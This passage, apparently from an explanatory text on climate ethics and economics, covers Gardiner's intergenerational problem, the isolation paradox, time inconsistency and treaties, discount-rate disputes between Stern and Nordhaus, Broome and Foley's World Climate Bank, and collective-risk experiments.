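Gardiner acknowledges in his 2011 book, quoted by Vladimirova (2014) in *The Pure Intergenerational Problem and the UNESCO Decade of Education*, that the pure form of his model rarely, if ever, occurs. He argues that the basic structure still holds when generations overlap considerably, and the pension example supports him for harms that are centuries away.

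Some philosophers try to link the present to distant generations through a chain of obligations instead of a chain of exchanges. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* argues that people reciprocate what they received from earlier generations by giving to later ones. Howarth argues that people who leave their grandchildren worse off also wrong their own children, by making it harder for the children to meet their obligations while living well. These arguments may show why a generation ought to restrain itself, but they don't make restraint in a selfish generation's interest. *A Contract on Future Generations?* argues that theories of morality as mutual advantage face fundamental difficulties in dealing with future generations, even when they link the generations in a chain.

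### Divided generations, descendants and disasters

A generation is made up of people who disagree, and some of them have far more to lose from climate change than others. A study by Wim Thiery and colleagues, which Gardiner cites, found that future warming makes little difference to the number of extreme events that people over 55 in 2020 will live through. Children under 10 in 2020 face about four times as many over their lives, even if warming stops at 1.5°C. So the conflict between generations already divides people who are alive together, and the young can vote and protest, unlike people born in 2150. But disagreement within a generation also makes restraint harder to organise. Even a generation that wanted to protect the future would have to stop its own countries from free riding on one another.

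A more hopeful objection is that people care about their descendants. In the first example, a generation would restrain itself if it gave its successor's gains at least 40% of the weight it gave its own, because 40% of 5 is 2. Vladimirova argues that schools should therefore teach people to care about the distant future, and quotes Gardiner as saying that any practical solution will have to allow for altruistic motives. But she reports his view that when environmental policy refers to future generations, it usually means children and grandchildren. Concern may not be enough either, since *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"* (2026) suggests that even people deeply worried about the climate may be ambivalent about acting.

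Later generations may also be much richer. This weakens the moral case against a first generation that refuses to begin, although Gardiner's problem remains because each later generation would still pay 2 and receive 5. Suppose those numbers are sums of money and the next generation is four times as rich, so that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to it. The gain of 5 then counts for only 1.25, less than the cost of 2. Governments might also pass the bill to richer descendants through public debt. Vladimirova replies that some damage may become impossible to repair past a certain point, however wealthy people are. The objection based on wealth is therefore stronger for losses that money can make up for than for a collapsed ice sheet.

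Gardiner argues in *Saved by Disaster?* that even if disasters come soon enough to frighten the living into action, people who act for this reason will still ignore every effect of their emissions after their own lifetimes. Suppose each unit of abatement is worth 1 to the living and 4 to later people. A selfish generation will abate until the next unit costs 1, when it should continue until the cost reaches 5. If the cost of each additional unit rises steadily from zero, that generation will do only a fifth of the abatement it should.

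People frightened by climate change may not respond by cutting emissions. Cuts take decades to have much effect, whereas sea walls and air conditioning help sooner, and people may burn more fuel to provide them. Gardiner warns that worsening climate change could set off the equivalent of an arms race between generations, with each protecting itself in ways that harm the next.

### Recent disputes over Gardiner's account

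The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf argued in 2022 that cheap renewable energy has largely ended the conflict, because the present generation no longer loses more than it gains by cutting emissions. In the first example, if restraint left a generation better off by 1 instead of worse off by 2, even a selfish generation would choose it. Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, replies that investors follow profits rather than prices, and that fossil fuels often remain more profitable. He also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that fossil fuels received $7 trillion in subsidies in 2022, though most of that total is pollution damage and forgone taxes rather than government spending.

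Moellendorf is right about emissions cuts that already pay for themselves, and many more do now than when Gardiner first described the problem. His argument does not cover cuts that remain expensive, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Gardiner adds that economic growth has so far outweighed the gains from cleaner energy.

Fritsch complains that Gardiner says too little about capitalism. Companies compete for quick profits, pass costs to people who cannot object, and can threaten to move abroad if a government regulates them. Fritsch therefore thinks that new political institutions will fail unless governments also challenge private ownership of energy. Gardiner accepts that markets are part of the problem, and says he never meant his analysis to be a complete explanation. But he points out that many large fossil fuel producers are state-owned and that the Soviet economies had poor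 environmental records. Fritsch concedes that any economic system can pass costs to the future, so they disagree mainly about how much worse capitalism makes the problem.

In *We never had Paris*, a response to Gardiner's paper, Shahar and Schmidtz (2026) accept most of his analysis but object to the metaphor of a perfect storm. They argue that the metaphor suggests a freak event, whereas diplomacy normally fails on problems this hard. Gardiner replies that he no longer calls the storm unusual. He now describes the temptation to exploit later generations as a persistent threat that also arises with nuclear waste, soil erosion and artificial intelligence, and he expects such problems to become more common.

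Gardiner proposes a global constitutional convention to design institutions that would protect future generations. Shahar and Schmidtz doubt that one will be held soon, and Gardiner's own account supports their doubt, since governments that favour their current citizens would have to agree to it. He places the responsibility on those citizens, arguing that people delegate their duties to governments and so must press for reform or build new institutions when governments fail to carry out those duties.

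## Why might people who care about the future still do too little for it?

Many people care about the future, but economists have found two reasons why they might still do too little for it. First, people alive at the same time may each be unwilling to save alone, even though they would all agree to a rule making everyone save. Second, each generation or government may want restraint to begin with the next one.

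### The isolation paradox

Suppose 100 people can each save something for the future. Each person who saves loses 1 unit and gives future people 3 units in total. Each person values a unit gained by future people as much as gaining 0.2 units herself, and minds a unit lost by a contemporary as much as losing 0.1 units herself. The table shows what she gets, counting her concern for others.

| Others who save | Value to a person who saves | Value to a person who does not |
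| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 24.6 | 25 |
| 99 | 49.1 | 49.5 |

Her own saving gives future people 3, which is worth 0.6 to her, but it costs her 1. She is therefore better off by 0.4 if she doesn't save, whatever the others do. Now suppose all 100 people vote on a rule that makes everyone save. Future people would gain 300, which is worth 60 to her. The rule would cost her 10.9, with 1 for her own saving and 9.9 because she cares about what the other 99 give up. She votes for the rule, and so does everybody else.

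This is a prisoner's dilemma among people who are not selfish. Each person gains 0.6 and loses only 0.1 when someone else saves, so each is willing to save in return for others saving too. Even a pact between two people would leave each of them 0.1 better off.

The economist Amartya Sen described this situation in 1961 and named it the isolation paradox, because nobody will save in isolation. Stephen Marglin made a similar argument in 1963. Both asked how much a nation should invest for later generations, and whether private saving was a good guide.

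People in the example care equally about all future people, but most parents care more about their own children. Sen's general condition allows for this. *Cross-dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje, 2020) restates the condition: the paradox arises if people favour the present generation over the next more strongly within their own family than in other families.

Suppose a mother values a unit for her own heirs at 0.25 of a unit for herself. She saves until the last unit she puts aside gives them only 4 units, which are worth as much to her as the unit she gives up. If another family saved one more unit at the same return, its heirs would also get 4 units. She values each of these at 0.2, so she would gain 0.8, and she would lose 0.1 out of sympathy for the parents. She would therefore like that family to save more, and it feels the same about hers. But if she valued units for other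 people's heirs at only 0.025, her gain would be 0.1, the same as her loss, and she would have no reason to want a rule requiring both families to save more.

Economists often use people's saving to estimate how much weight society wants to give the future. If the paradox holds, that estimate is too low. Nesje starts with Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year for discounting future well-being and assumes, for illustration, that concern for other families' descendants adds 10% or 20% to the concern that people's saving reveals. The rate then falls to 1.2% or 0.9%. In a later version of the paper, Nesje (2022) calculates that these lower rates raise the weight on well-being a century from now by 34% and 81%.

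### When a promise is enough

In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) contrasted the isolation paradox with what he called the assurance problem, a coordination game in which saving is a person's best choice only if everyone else saves. Suppose each of the 100 people would be ashamed to be the only one who did not save, and counts that shame as a loss of 0.5. If the other 99 save, a person now gets 49.1 by saving and 49 by not saving, so she saves. If anyone else does not save, she does not save either.

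Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, points out that everyone holding back is still an equilibrium, as in other coordination games. But people who trust each other will keep a promise to save, whereas in the isolation paradox each would gain 0.4 by breaking it.

Hammond considers several ways to turn the isolation paradox into an assurance problem. People might get a warm glow from saving. They might also act as if their own choice influenced everyone else's, even though they know it doesn't, which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called quasi-magical thinking. Someone who thinks this way compares a world where nearly everyone saves with one where hardly anyone does, and so decides to save. Such thinking can sustain cooperation only if enough people share it.

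People may do less for future generations when they have to decide alongside their contemporaries. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in France in which five generations of players took units from a shared stock of 60. The stock was renewed for the next generation only if the current one took 30 or less. When one person decided for a whole generation, 97.8% of first-generation decisions stayed within that limit. In other games, three people decided at the same time without talking, and each could take up to 20. Only 69.9% took 10 or less, an equal share of the limit.

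If three people each have a 70% chance of holding back, all three will do so only about a third of the time. The stock lasted longer than this suggests because some players took much less than their share, which made up for the greedier ones. The lone deciders' restraint suggests that most players did care about those who came after them. Bayle and colleagues attribute the difference to players' expectations of one another. In their model, a person limits herself to 10 units if the weight she gives the future, multiplied by the chance that her restraint will succeed, is at least 0.25. Someone who gives the future a weight of 0.5 therefore needs to think her restraint has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. Brown University (2014) also reported that most people in another laboratory game would make sacrifices if assured that others would too.

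One person deciding alone in this experiment could save the whole stock, which no individual can do for the climate. The result therefore fits an assurance problem better than the isolation paradox, in which a person would refuse to save even if they were certain that everyone else would save.

### Does the paradox justify a lower discount rate?

Some economists argued that because private saving understates people's concern for the future, governments should evaluate public projects at a discount rate below the market interest rate. More projects with distant benefits would then be approved. Warr and Wright (1981) disagreed in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*. In their three-period model of the economy, which assumed the same pattern of concern for later generations, the market rate was the right one whether or not the paradox existed. They defended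 this position again in *The isolation paradox, the social discount rate, and neutrality* (Wright and Warr, 1990).

A related result about charity helps explain why public investment may achieve less than it seems to. Warr (1982) showed in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* that when a government gives a dollar to people whom donors already support, the donors cut their gifts by a dollar. Similarly, if the government taxed parents to invest for their children, the parents might leave smaller bequests and cancel the effect.

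Caplin and Leahy (2023) add in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate* that low-return projects are a wasteful way to help future people. Suppose a public project turns 1 today into 3 for the next generation, while an ordinary investment would turn it into 4. The government could instead leave the money in the ordinary investment and later transfer some of the proceeds from the old to the young.

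These objections concern the discount rate, so the 100 people would still vote for their rule. Warr's offsetting also stops once private gifts have fallen to zero, and in the example nobody was saving voluntarily in the first place. Caplin and Leahy deliberately leave out externalities such as pollution, and they assume that governments can transfer money between generations without political obstacles. Their alternative depends on a future government making the transfer, which it may decide not to do.

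### Restraint that always begins with the next generation

In *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, Phelps and Pollak (1968) studied generations that care about all their successors but care more about themselves. Suppose a generation that restrains itself loses 2 units of welfare and the next gains 3. Suppose also that each generation gives every later one, however distant, half the weight it gives itself.

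If each generation can give up 2 to provide 3 to the next, and values the welfare of all later generations at half its own, the first generation will refuse to restrain itself because it would lose 2 and value the second generation's gain at only 1.5. But it would like the second generation to act, because it counts both that generation's loss of 2 and the third generation's gain of 3 at half their value, for a net gain of 0.5. Once in power, the second generation counts its own loss in full and also refuses. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that looks best now will not look best to the people who must carry it out.

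| Generations that restrain themselves | Value to the first generation |
| --- | --- |
| The first only | −0.5 |
| The first and second | 0 |
| The first, second and third | 0.5 |
| The second and third only | 1 |

The first generation therefore gains from a rule that binds it and at least the next two generations, whereas a wholly selfish generation would gain nothing from binding anyone. The first generation would gain even more if the rule started with the second. But the second would then want to postpone the rule again, so it might never take effect.

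The conflict between generations arises because the first treats the second and third as equals, while the second puts itself ahead of the third. Discounting alone would not cause it. Suppose the first generation gave each later one half the weight of the one before, so the second counted for 0.5 and the third for 0.25. It would then value restraint by the second generation at −0.25. It would want neither itself nor the second generation to show restraint, and the two would agree.

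The isolation paradox can itself cause time inconsistency. In Nesje's model, people care about other families' children, who will in turn care about those people's grandchildren. Suppose there are two families, and people give their own children a weight of 0.5 and the other family's children 0.2. Their own grandchildren then get a weight of 0.29, with 0.25 coming through their children and 0.04 through the other family's children. They discount their children by half relative to themselves, but their grandchildren by only 42% relative to their children. But the children, once in charge, will discount the grandchildren by half. This effect fades as the number of families grows.

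Elections can have a similar result even if voters are consistent. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, assume that a party values public money more when in office, where it can choose how to spend it. A party that may lose the next election would rather its opponents spent money on cutting emissions than on projects it dislikes, but while in power it prefers to fund its own projects. This bias toward the present is stronger when parties disagree more or replace one another often.

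### Using a treaty to bind later governments

A government that wants its successors to cut emissions could pass a law requiring the cuts, but a later government could repeal it. Harstad and Kessler argue that a treaty can be harder to escape.

A country might try to bind itself alone by threatening that if any government breaks the rule, restraint will end for good. In the example of generations above, that threat would be enough to make each one comply, as long as there were always more to come. But after a breach, the next government would have as much to gain from the rule as its predecessors did, so it could announce a fresh start and leave the breach unpunished. A treaty would make this harder because the government would have to persuade other countries to overlook the breach, although they may also prefer to forgive it, as they do in Barrett's model of retaliation.

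Harstad and Kessler show that the wish to bind successors can make treaties larger. In their model, as in the simplest treaty models, members choose the abatement that is best for them jointly. A treaty can then have up to 2 + √(1 + (1 − *β*²)/*s*²) members, where *β* is the weight a government gives to later periods, on top of ordinary discounting, and *s* is the harm a ton of pollution does to each foreign country relative to the harm at home.

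| Harm to each foreign country relative to harm at home | Largest treaty if *β* is 1 | Largest treaty if *β* is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3 | 10 |
| 20% | 3 | 6 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 |

The last row applies to carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever a country emits it. The limit for a carbon dioxide treaty stays at three, no matter how biased governments are toward the present. The argument is much stronger for wetlands or local air pollution, where most of the benefit of restraint goes to the country that exercises it.

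A treaty with a fixed, modest requirement can do better. If *β* is 0.5, each government would most like its successors to abate twice as much as they otherwise would, and would accept a treaty requiring up to three times as much as they otherwise would. Every country would sign such a treaty, even for carbon dioxide, to control its own successors. However, with ten countries, the ideal amount of abatement would be twenty times what they would do without a treaty.

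Such a treaty has to take effect later, because a government that had to make immediate cuts would bear some of the cost and be less willing to sign. A government that cares very little about the future would also break a treaty its predecessor had signed, because the other countries' retaliation would come too late to matter to it.

Harstad and Kessler point to the Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, which grew from 23 members in 1975 to 172 although its obligations hardly changed. In standard treaty models, a country joins only because its membership leads the others to do more, so these models cannot explain that growth. But a new member has to designate only one wetland, so countries may also have joined because joining required little of them. Democracies sign more environmental treaties than autocracies. The theory predicts this if democratic governments change more often, but democracies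 also differ from autocracies in many other ways. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and later withdrew, so a treaty does not always bind later governments.

### Climate laws and guardians for the future

Some countries have tried to bind themselves through domestic institutions. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions about twelve years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports to Parliament each year on progress. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan interviewed people involved in British climate policy, who credited the law with improving political debate and helping to cut emissions from electricity generation. Britain met its first three limits, but the committee attributed much of the margin on the third to outside events such as the pandemic.

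Shaikh Eskander and Fankhauser compared 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They estimated that each new climate law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% a year in its first three years and 1.79% a year after that. The estimate covers many kinds of climate law, so it does not isolate the effect of independent advisers. Countries that pass many climate laws may also be more willing to cut emissions without them.

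A law like Britain's Climate Change Act makes it embarrassing for a government to abandon its targets, but it cannot stop Parliament from changing them. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, which had supported the act in 2008, promised to repeal it if elected.

Wales appointed a commissioner for future generations under a law passed in 2015. The commissioner can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations, which the bodies may reject if they give reasons. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies supported the law and had begun to change how they worked, but needed to go further. Short-term funding made it hard for them to plan ahead. The commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The government also objected to the motorway's cost, so it is hard to say how much the commissioner's view mattered.

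Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the right to demand information and comment on bills. Some members complained that the office cost too much and interfered with their work. Parliament did not replace the first commissioner when his term ended in 2006, and it abolished the post in 2010. Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the post to a deputy's position in 2012. These cases fit the theory of time inconsistency well, since each country's parliament weakened or abolished an office that an earlier one had set up.

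In the example of generations, each generation would restrain itself without any rule if it counted the next one at least two thirds as much as itself, instead of half. Researchers in Japan have tried to make people care more about the future when they make decisions, an approach they call Future Design. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for the next group. Normally, 28% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% when one member was assigned to speak for later groups.

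In 2015 the town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried a similar method with residents planning for 2060. Some groups planned as themselves, while others imagined they were living in 2060. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported that when the groups negotiated a joint plan, more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the groups that had imagined living in 2060. The trial was small, and the residents did not have to pay for their proposals immediately. Kamijo's students did give up money, but only small amounts.

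## Must the present generation accept lower living standards?

The models of generations above assume that restraint makes the people who exercise it worse off. For the world as a whole, the loss looks fairly small. In 2022 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded that limiting warming to 2°C would leave world output in 2050 a few percentage points lower than current policies would (Euronews, 2022). That figure leaves out the benefits of a cooler climate. The panel also expected output to at least double between 2020 and 2050, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *IPCC AR6 WGIII Investing in a net zero economy* (2022).

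Suppose output would otherwise rise from 100 to 200, and emissions cuts reduce the final level by 3%, to 194. Growth falls from about 2.3% to 2.2% a year, and output reaches 200 about sixteen months later than it would have without the cuts. On average, people give up some growth but still become much richer than they are now.

The cost varies widely between regions, and within them coal miners and owners of oil fields have more to lose than most people. Governments can shift much of the burden by choosing who gets the revenue from a carbon price. The IPCC estimates that the tenth of households with the highest emissions per person cause 34–45% of household emissions worldwide, and the bottom half 13–15%. Suppose the average person emits 5 tons a year, the top tenth cause 40% of the total and the bottom half 14%. If everyone pays $50 a ton and the revenue is shared equally, each person receives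 $250. On average, people in the bottom half pay $70 and gain a net $180, while those in the top tenth pay $1,000 and lose a net $750. Sharing the money worldwide would mean sending much of it from rich countries to poor ones, which voters in rich countries might not accept.

Some of the benefits arrive soon. A UN report of September 2026 examined 25 measures against climate change and air pollution, including cleaner cooking and lower methane emissions. IIASA's *Investing in climate and clean air action can deliver 15-fold returns* (2026) puts their yearly benefits at 2.8% of world output in 2035 and 11.4% in 2100, and their return at about $15 per dollar invested. Much of the early gain goes to people now alive, because the measures could prevent 144 million premature deaths from air pollution by 2050. But the $15 includes a money value for longer and healthier lives, so it doesn't mean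 incomes would rise by that much.

Other estimates favour acting early. Semafor's *Climate change could slash global GDP by a third by century's end* (2025) reports that researchers at the Boston Consulting Group and the University of Cambridge compared investments worth 1% to 2% of cumulative world output with losses of up to 34% from unchecked warming. Estimates of climate damage remain disputed. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 3* concludes that overshooting 1.5°C would probably cost the world more than avoiding it. Overshooting is cheaper only in scenarios with very low damage, no side benefits such as cleaner air, and a high discount rate.

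### How discounting sets the sacrifice

Economists usually derive the discount rate from a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate, and *ρ* is pure time preference, the rate at which later people's well-being counts for less only because they live later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and *η* measures aversion to inequality. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2. So *ηg* discounts future money because future people are likely to be richer and to need it less.

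The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate economics for the British government. Nordhaus criticised its discount rate and defended a much higher one.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure time preference, *ρ* | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Aversion to inequality, *η* | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption, *g* | 1.3% | 2% |
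| Discount rate, *r* | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

A government using Stern's rate would spend up to $249,000 today to prevent that damage, about 53 times as much as one using Nordhaus's. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Stern concluded that the world should cut emissions aggressively and rapidly, while Nordhaus concluded that it should act moderately and slowly.

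Stern chose his pure time preference on ethical grounds, as *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) notes, while Nordhaus calibrated his together with *η* to fit observed economic behaviour. At Stern's 0.1%, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for 90% as much as ours, and at Nordhaus's 1.5% it counts for 23%. This difference in pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap between their discount rates. If Nordhaus had used 0.1% and kept his other numbers, his discount rate would have been 4.1%, and the damage would still have been worth only $18,000 today. The rest of the gap comes from their different assumptions about how much richer future people will be and how much less an extra dollar will matter to them.

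That part of the argument depends on continued growth. If climate change made people poorer by 1% a year, Nordhaus's other numbers would give a discount rate of −0.5%, and a dollar of future damage would count for more than a dollar today.

The two sides also disagreed about where the numbers should come from. Nordhaus and the economist Martin Weitzman held that economists should take values from the preferences people reveal in markets, not from ethics. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, replies that this is itself an ethical theory. He is right that a market rate can't settle what we owe to people who aren't born yet, since they take no part in the market. But Nordhaus's side can use Caplin and Leahy's argument that low-return projects are a wasteful way to help future people, which doesn't rely on impatience.

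### What experts think now

Expert opinion has since settled closer to Stern. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports on a 2018 survey by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, in which over 200 experts recommended a median discount rate of 2% and a mean of 2.27%. More than 90% of them found a rate between 1% and 3% acceptable, a range that includes Stern's rate but not Nordhaus's. At 2%, the $1 million of damage is worth $138,000 today.

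Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but disagree on why*, found that philosophers as a group also support a 2% discount rate. Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, though all had expertise in discounting.

*Meta-emulation* (2025) finds that published estimates of the social cost of carbon assume more impatience than surveyed experts think is right. Correcting for this lowers the median estimate by $21 per ton of carbon, or about $6 per ton of carbon dioxide. Evidence on *η* is less clear. The experts largely agree with the values in the published estimates, but a review of studies of actual behaviour suggests a higher *η* and therefore a lower social cost of carbon.

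Disagreement about the right discount rate can be a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future. Weitzman asked 2,160 economists for their preferred rates and derived from their answers a single rate that falls over time. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) applies this method to climate damage. If a government thinks Stern's and Nordhaus's rates are equally likely to be right, it can average the present values they give. For damage ten years away, this is equivalent to using a single rate of 3.2%. For damage a hundred years away, the equivalent rate is 2.1%, because the present value is almost zero at Nordhaus's rate and nearly all of the average comes from Stern's.

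Some people object to using a compromise discount rate. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) calls the debate "considerable and unresolved" and describes an alternative that uses the whole range of rates. For each policy, a planner calculates how far it would fall short of the best policy under each combination of rate and climate model, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

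### Efficiency without sacrifice

Stern and Nordhaus agreed that the best response to climate change would require people alive today to consume somewhat less. The economist Duncan Foley and the philosopher John Broome argue that the world could control climate change without anyone having to make this sacrifice. Foley wrote in 2009 that it is a "misperception" to think that controlling global warming is costly.

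*A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) argues that because emissions are an externality, people burn some fuel even when the harm exceeds the benefit. Eliminating this waste creates a gain that people can share, so it could make some people better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. On this view, the political question is how to divide a surplus rather than who should bear a cost.

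Suppose the present generation can spend 1 unit of wealth on abatement and spare future generations a loss of 3. The present generation also leaves them other wealth, such as roads, and it could leave 2 units less and consume the difference itself.

| Choice of the present generation | Present | Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0 |
| Abate and leave as much other wealth as before | −1 | 3 |
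| Abate and leave 2 less | 1 | 1 |

In the last row both generations gain, although future people give nothing back to the present. Broome and Foley explain this with two islands. Windward Island's factories cover Leeward Island in smog, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send a payment upwind. If nothing else passed between the islands, the Windward Islanders could reduce the smog only by making themselves worse off, as in the pure intergenerational problem. But suppose they regularly float gifts downwind. They can then cut the smog and compensate themselves by keeping some of the gifts. If they keep few enough, the Leeward Islanders are better off too.

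A wholly selfish generation would have no gifts to withhold. Broome and Foley think such a generation is unlikely, since most people with wealth leave some of it to others. They add that even a selfish generation could receive compensation through larger pensions, because generations overlap.

The example leaves out interest, and the argument holds in fewer cases once interest is included. If the present generation pays for abatement by building fewer roads, future generations lose the returns from those roads. Money invested at 5.5% triples in about twenty years, so spending 1 on abatement to prevent a loss of 3 is better than investing it only if the loss would come sooner than that. At 1.4%, the limit is 79 years. Broome and Foley's argument therefore doesn't depend on how much the present generation ought to care about the future, but it does depend on the returns from other investments,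 and economists disagree about those too.

### Borrowing to pay for abatement

In the real economy, Broome and Foley's plan is to build wind farms and insulate houses instead of building some roads and ships. Total consumption would stay the same, though people would consume different things. A government that controlled all investment could order the switch. In other economies, Broome and Foley would use a carbon price to make people choose cleaner goods, then compensate those who lose.

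Owners of fossil fuels would also be compensated, but only for what their reserves are really worth. Broome and Foley think the market overvalues them, because burning more than a fraction of known reserves would cause extreme climate change and wreck the economy that buys the fuel. The revenue from the carbon price would probably not cover all the compensation, even if governments used it to cut taxes that are more wasteful, so they would have to borrow the rest.

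Selling bonds on this scale would push up interest rates. Private companies would then cancel the conventional projects with the lowest returns, which is what Broome and Foley want, because it frees resources for abatement without reducing present consumption. They point out that people alive today lend the money, so this isn't literally borrowing from the future. When the bonds fall due, future taxpayers will pay future bondholders. The burden on future generations as a whole is that they inherit fewer roads and factories.

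Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank to issue the bonds. Climate change will unfold over 200 to 400 years, but lenders regard fifty years as long-term, and few governments could borrow for three centuries on reasonable terms. National governments would own the bank jointly. It would have first claim on revenue from a global carbon tax or emissions permit sales, and later on other national taxes as fossil fuel use declined. To stop countries from leaving, Broome and Foley would make bank membership a condition of belonging to the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. The philosopher Arrhenius, in *A world climate bank a response*, supports the idea as one important tool.

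### How large the transfers would be

Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues simulated such a policy in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2021). Their model divides the population into 55 overlapping age groups that care only about themselves, and includes coal, oil, gas and clean energy. They looked for the carbon tax and transfers that would raise every generation's welfare by the same percentage, and by as much as possible.

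With high estimates of climate damage, the best tax starts at $70 and rises by 1.5% a year. Everyone gains almost 5%, including people already old when the tax begins, but only with large transfers between generations. In the working-paper version, Kotlikoff and colleagues calculate that some current generations would receive as much as 10.3% of their lifetime consumption, and some future ones would pay as much as 50.1% of theirs. Even those who pay half gain because, in this scenario, unchecked warming would have cost them more.

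The working paper also estimates that, if damage is much lower, a carbon tax without transfers reduces the welfare of current generations by at most 0.84% and raises that of future generations by up to 7.54%. The whole scheme is meant to avoid that loss to current generations. Waiting twenty years to introduce the policy would roughly halve the total gain.

*Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, a later version by Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, divides the world into regions. It finds that equal gains for everyone would require exceptionally large payments from future generations in some regions. If no generation anywhere had to give up more than 10% of its consumption, everyone could still gain at least 4%. But the tax would do far too little unless all the major emitters, particularly China, adopted it immediately. Even if compensation settles the conflict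 between generations, each country can still be better off letting the others impose the tax.

### Justice and the charge of extortion

Broome and Foley don't think their plan is just. If you harm someone every day and your victim pays you to stop, you are both better off, but you have still done her an injustice. They say the present generation has no right to compensation for cutting its emissions, and they accept that the outcome would be better if that generation made a sacrifice. Bernstein (2016) notes that Broome calls this approach "efficiency with sacrifice". Broome and Foley recommend compensation because they have concluded from decades of climate talks that governments won't accept a sacrifice. They add that most of the present generation's gain should go to the poor and to people who have emitted little.

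Gardiner objects more strongly, arguing in *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2017) that one generation can extort payment from another and that some existing climate proposals already show the danger. He compares such a generation to a climate mafia posing as Robin Hood, because it can claim to take from richer people in the future to help poorer people now.

In the example, the future ends up 1 unit better off than if the present kept polluting, but 2 units worse off than if the present simply stopped harming it. Which comparison matters depends on whether the present is entitled to pollute, and Broome and Foley agree that it isn't. The arrangement also rewards threats. If the present were on course to do 6 units of damage instead of 3, it could keep up to 6 units of the future's inheritance and still claim that nobody was worse off.

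This is a good reason not to call the payment fair or treat it as a precedent for the next long-term problem. It is a weaker reason to refuse the deal if the alternative is continued pollution, since the future would then get 0 instead of 1. However, the philosopher Lawlor argues that the promise of a painless solution could harm both present and future generations. One danger is that governments might borrow from the future without abating. In the example, a generation that leaves 2 less and doesn't abate gains 2 instead of the 1 it gets by keeping the bargain, and the future loses 2. Borrowing therefore needs a strict rule that ties the money to abatement. Even then, the arrangement appeals to people who care somewhat about the future but won't make sacrifices for it, and not to people who don't care at all.

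### Could the debt last for centuries?

The higher interest rates that discourage roadbuilding would also discourage wind and solar power, whose owners pay most of the cost before they sell any electricity. Governments would have to offset this with subsidies or a higher carbon price. They would also pay more to refinance their existing debts, so a heavily indebted country might not be able to borrow enough. Borrowing also might not shift the cost to future generations at all, because parents might offset it by saving more for their children, as Warr's donors offset public aid by giving less.

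Later generations might refuse to pay. A government in 2150 would gain only its reputation with lenders by honouring a bond issued in 2030, and its voters might see no reason to pay for their ancestors' compensation. A default would spare the taxpayers of 2150 at the expense of that year's bondholders, but it wouldn't take back what the present had already consumed. The fear of a default would still lower the price of a 300-year bond from the start, because its first buyer expects to sell it to a younger investor, who expects to sell it in turn. The threat of exclusion from the World Trade Organization, which Broome and Foley suggest, helps only while that organization exists and its members are willing to carry out the threat.

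Some losses also have no price that later people could agree on. Stern (2026), in *The Stern Review*, writes that scientists now think warming of 2°C to 2.5°C could trigger the collapse of the Amazon forest or major ice sheets, and that expressing such catastrophes as a percentage of output "seems spurious". This strengthens the case for investing in abatement instead of roads, since future people can build a road but can't rebuild an ice sheet. But it also weakens the claim that nobody loses. An efficient policy stops cutting emissions when further cuts would cost more than the damage they prevent, so some damage remains. A family on a flooded coast may inherit none of the wealth that was supposed to compensate for it.

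## What do people do in experiments with shared and future losses?

The models above depend on assumptions about how selfish and patient people are and what they expect of one another. Researchers test these assumptions by having people play small versions of the climate problem for real money. The games leave out most of climate politics, but they let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the size of a risk or the date of a reward, and see how behaviour changes.

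### A shared target and a shared risk

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the collective-risk game, which researchers have since copied in many experiments. Six students each receive €40 and play ten rounds. In every round, each student puts €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account without talking to the others, and then sees what everyone gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left, and the money in the account pays for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it holds less, a random draw decides whether all six lose their remaining money.

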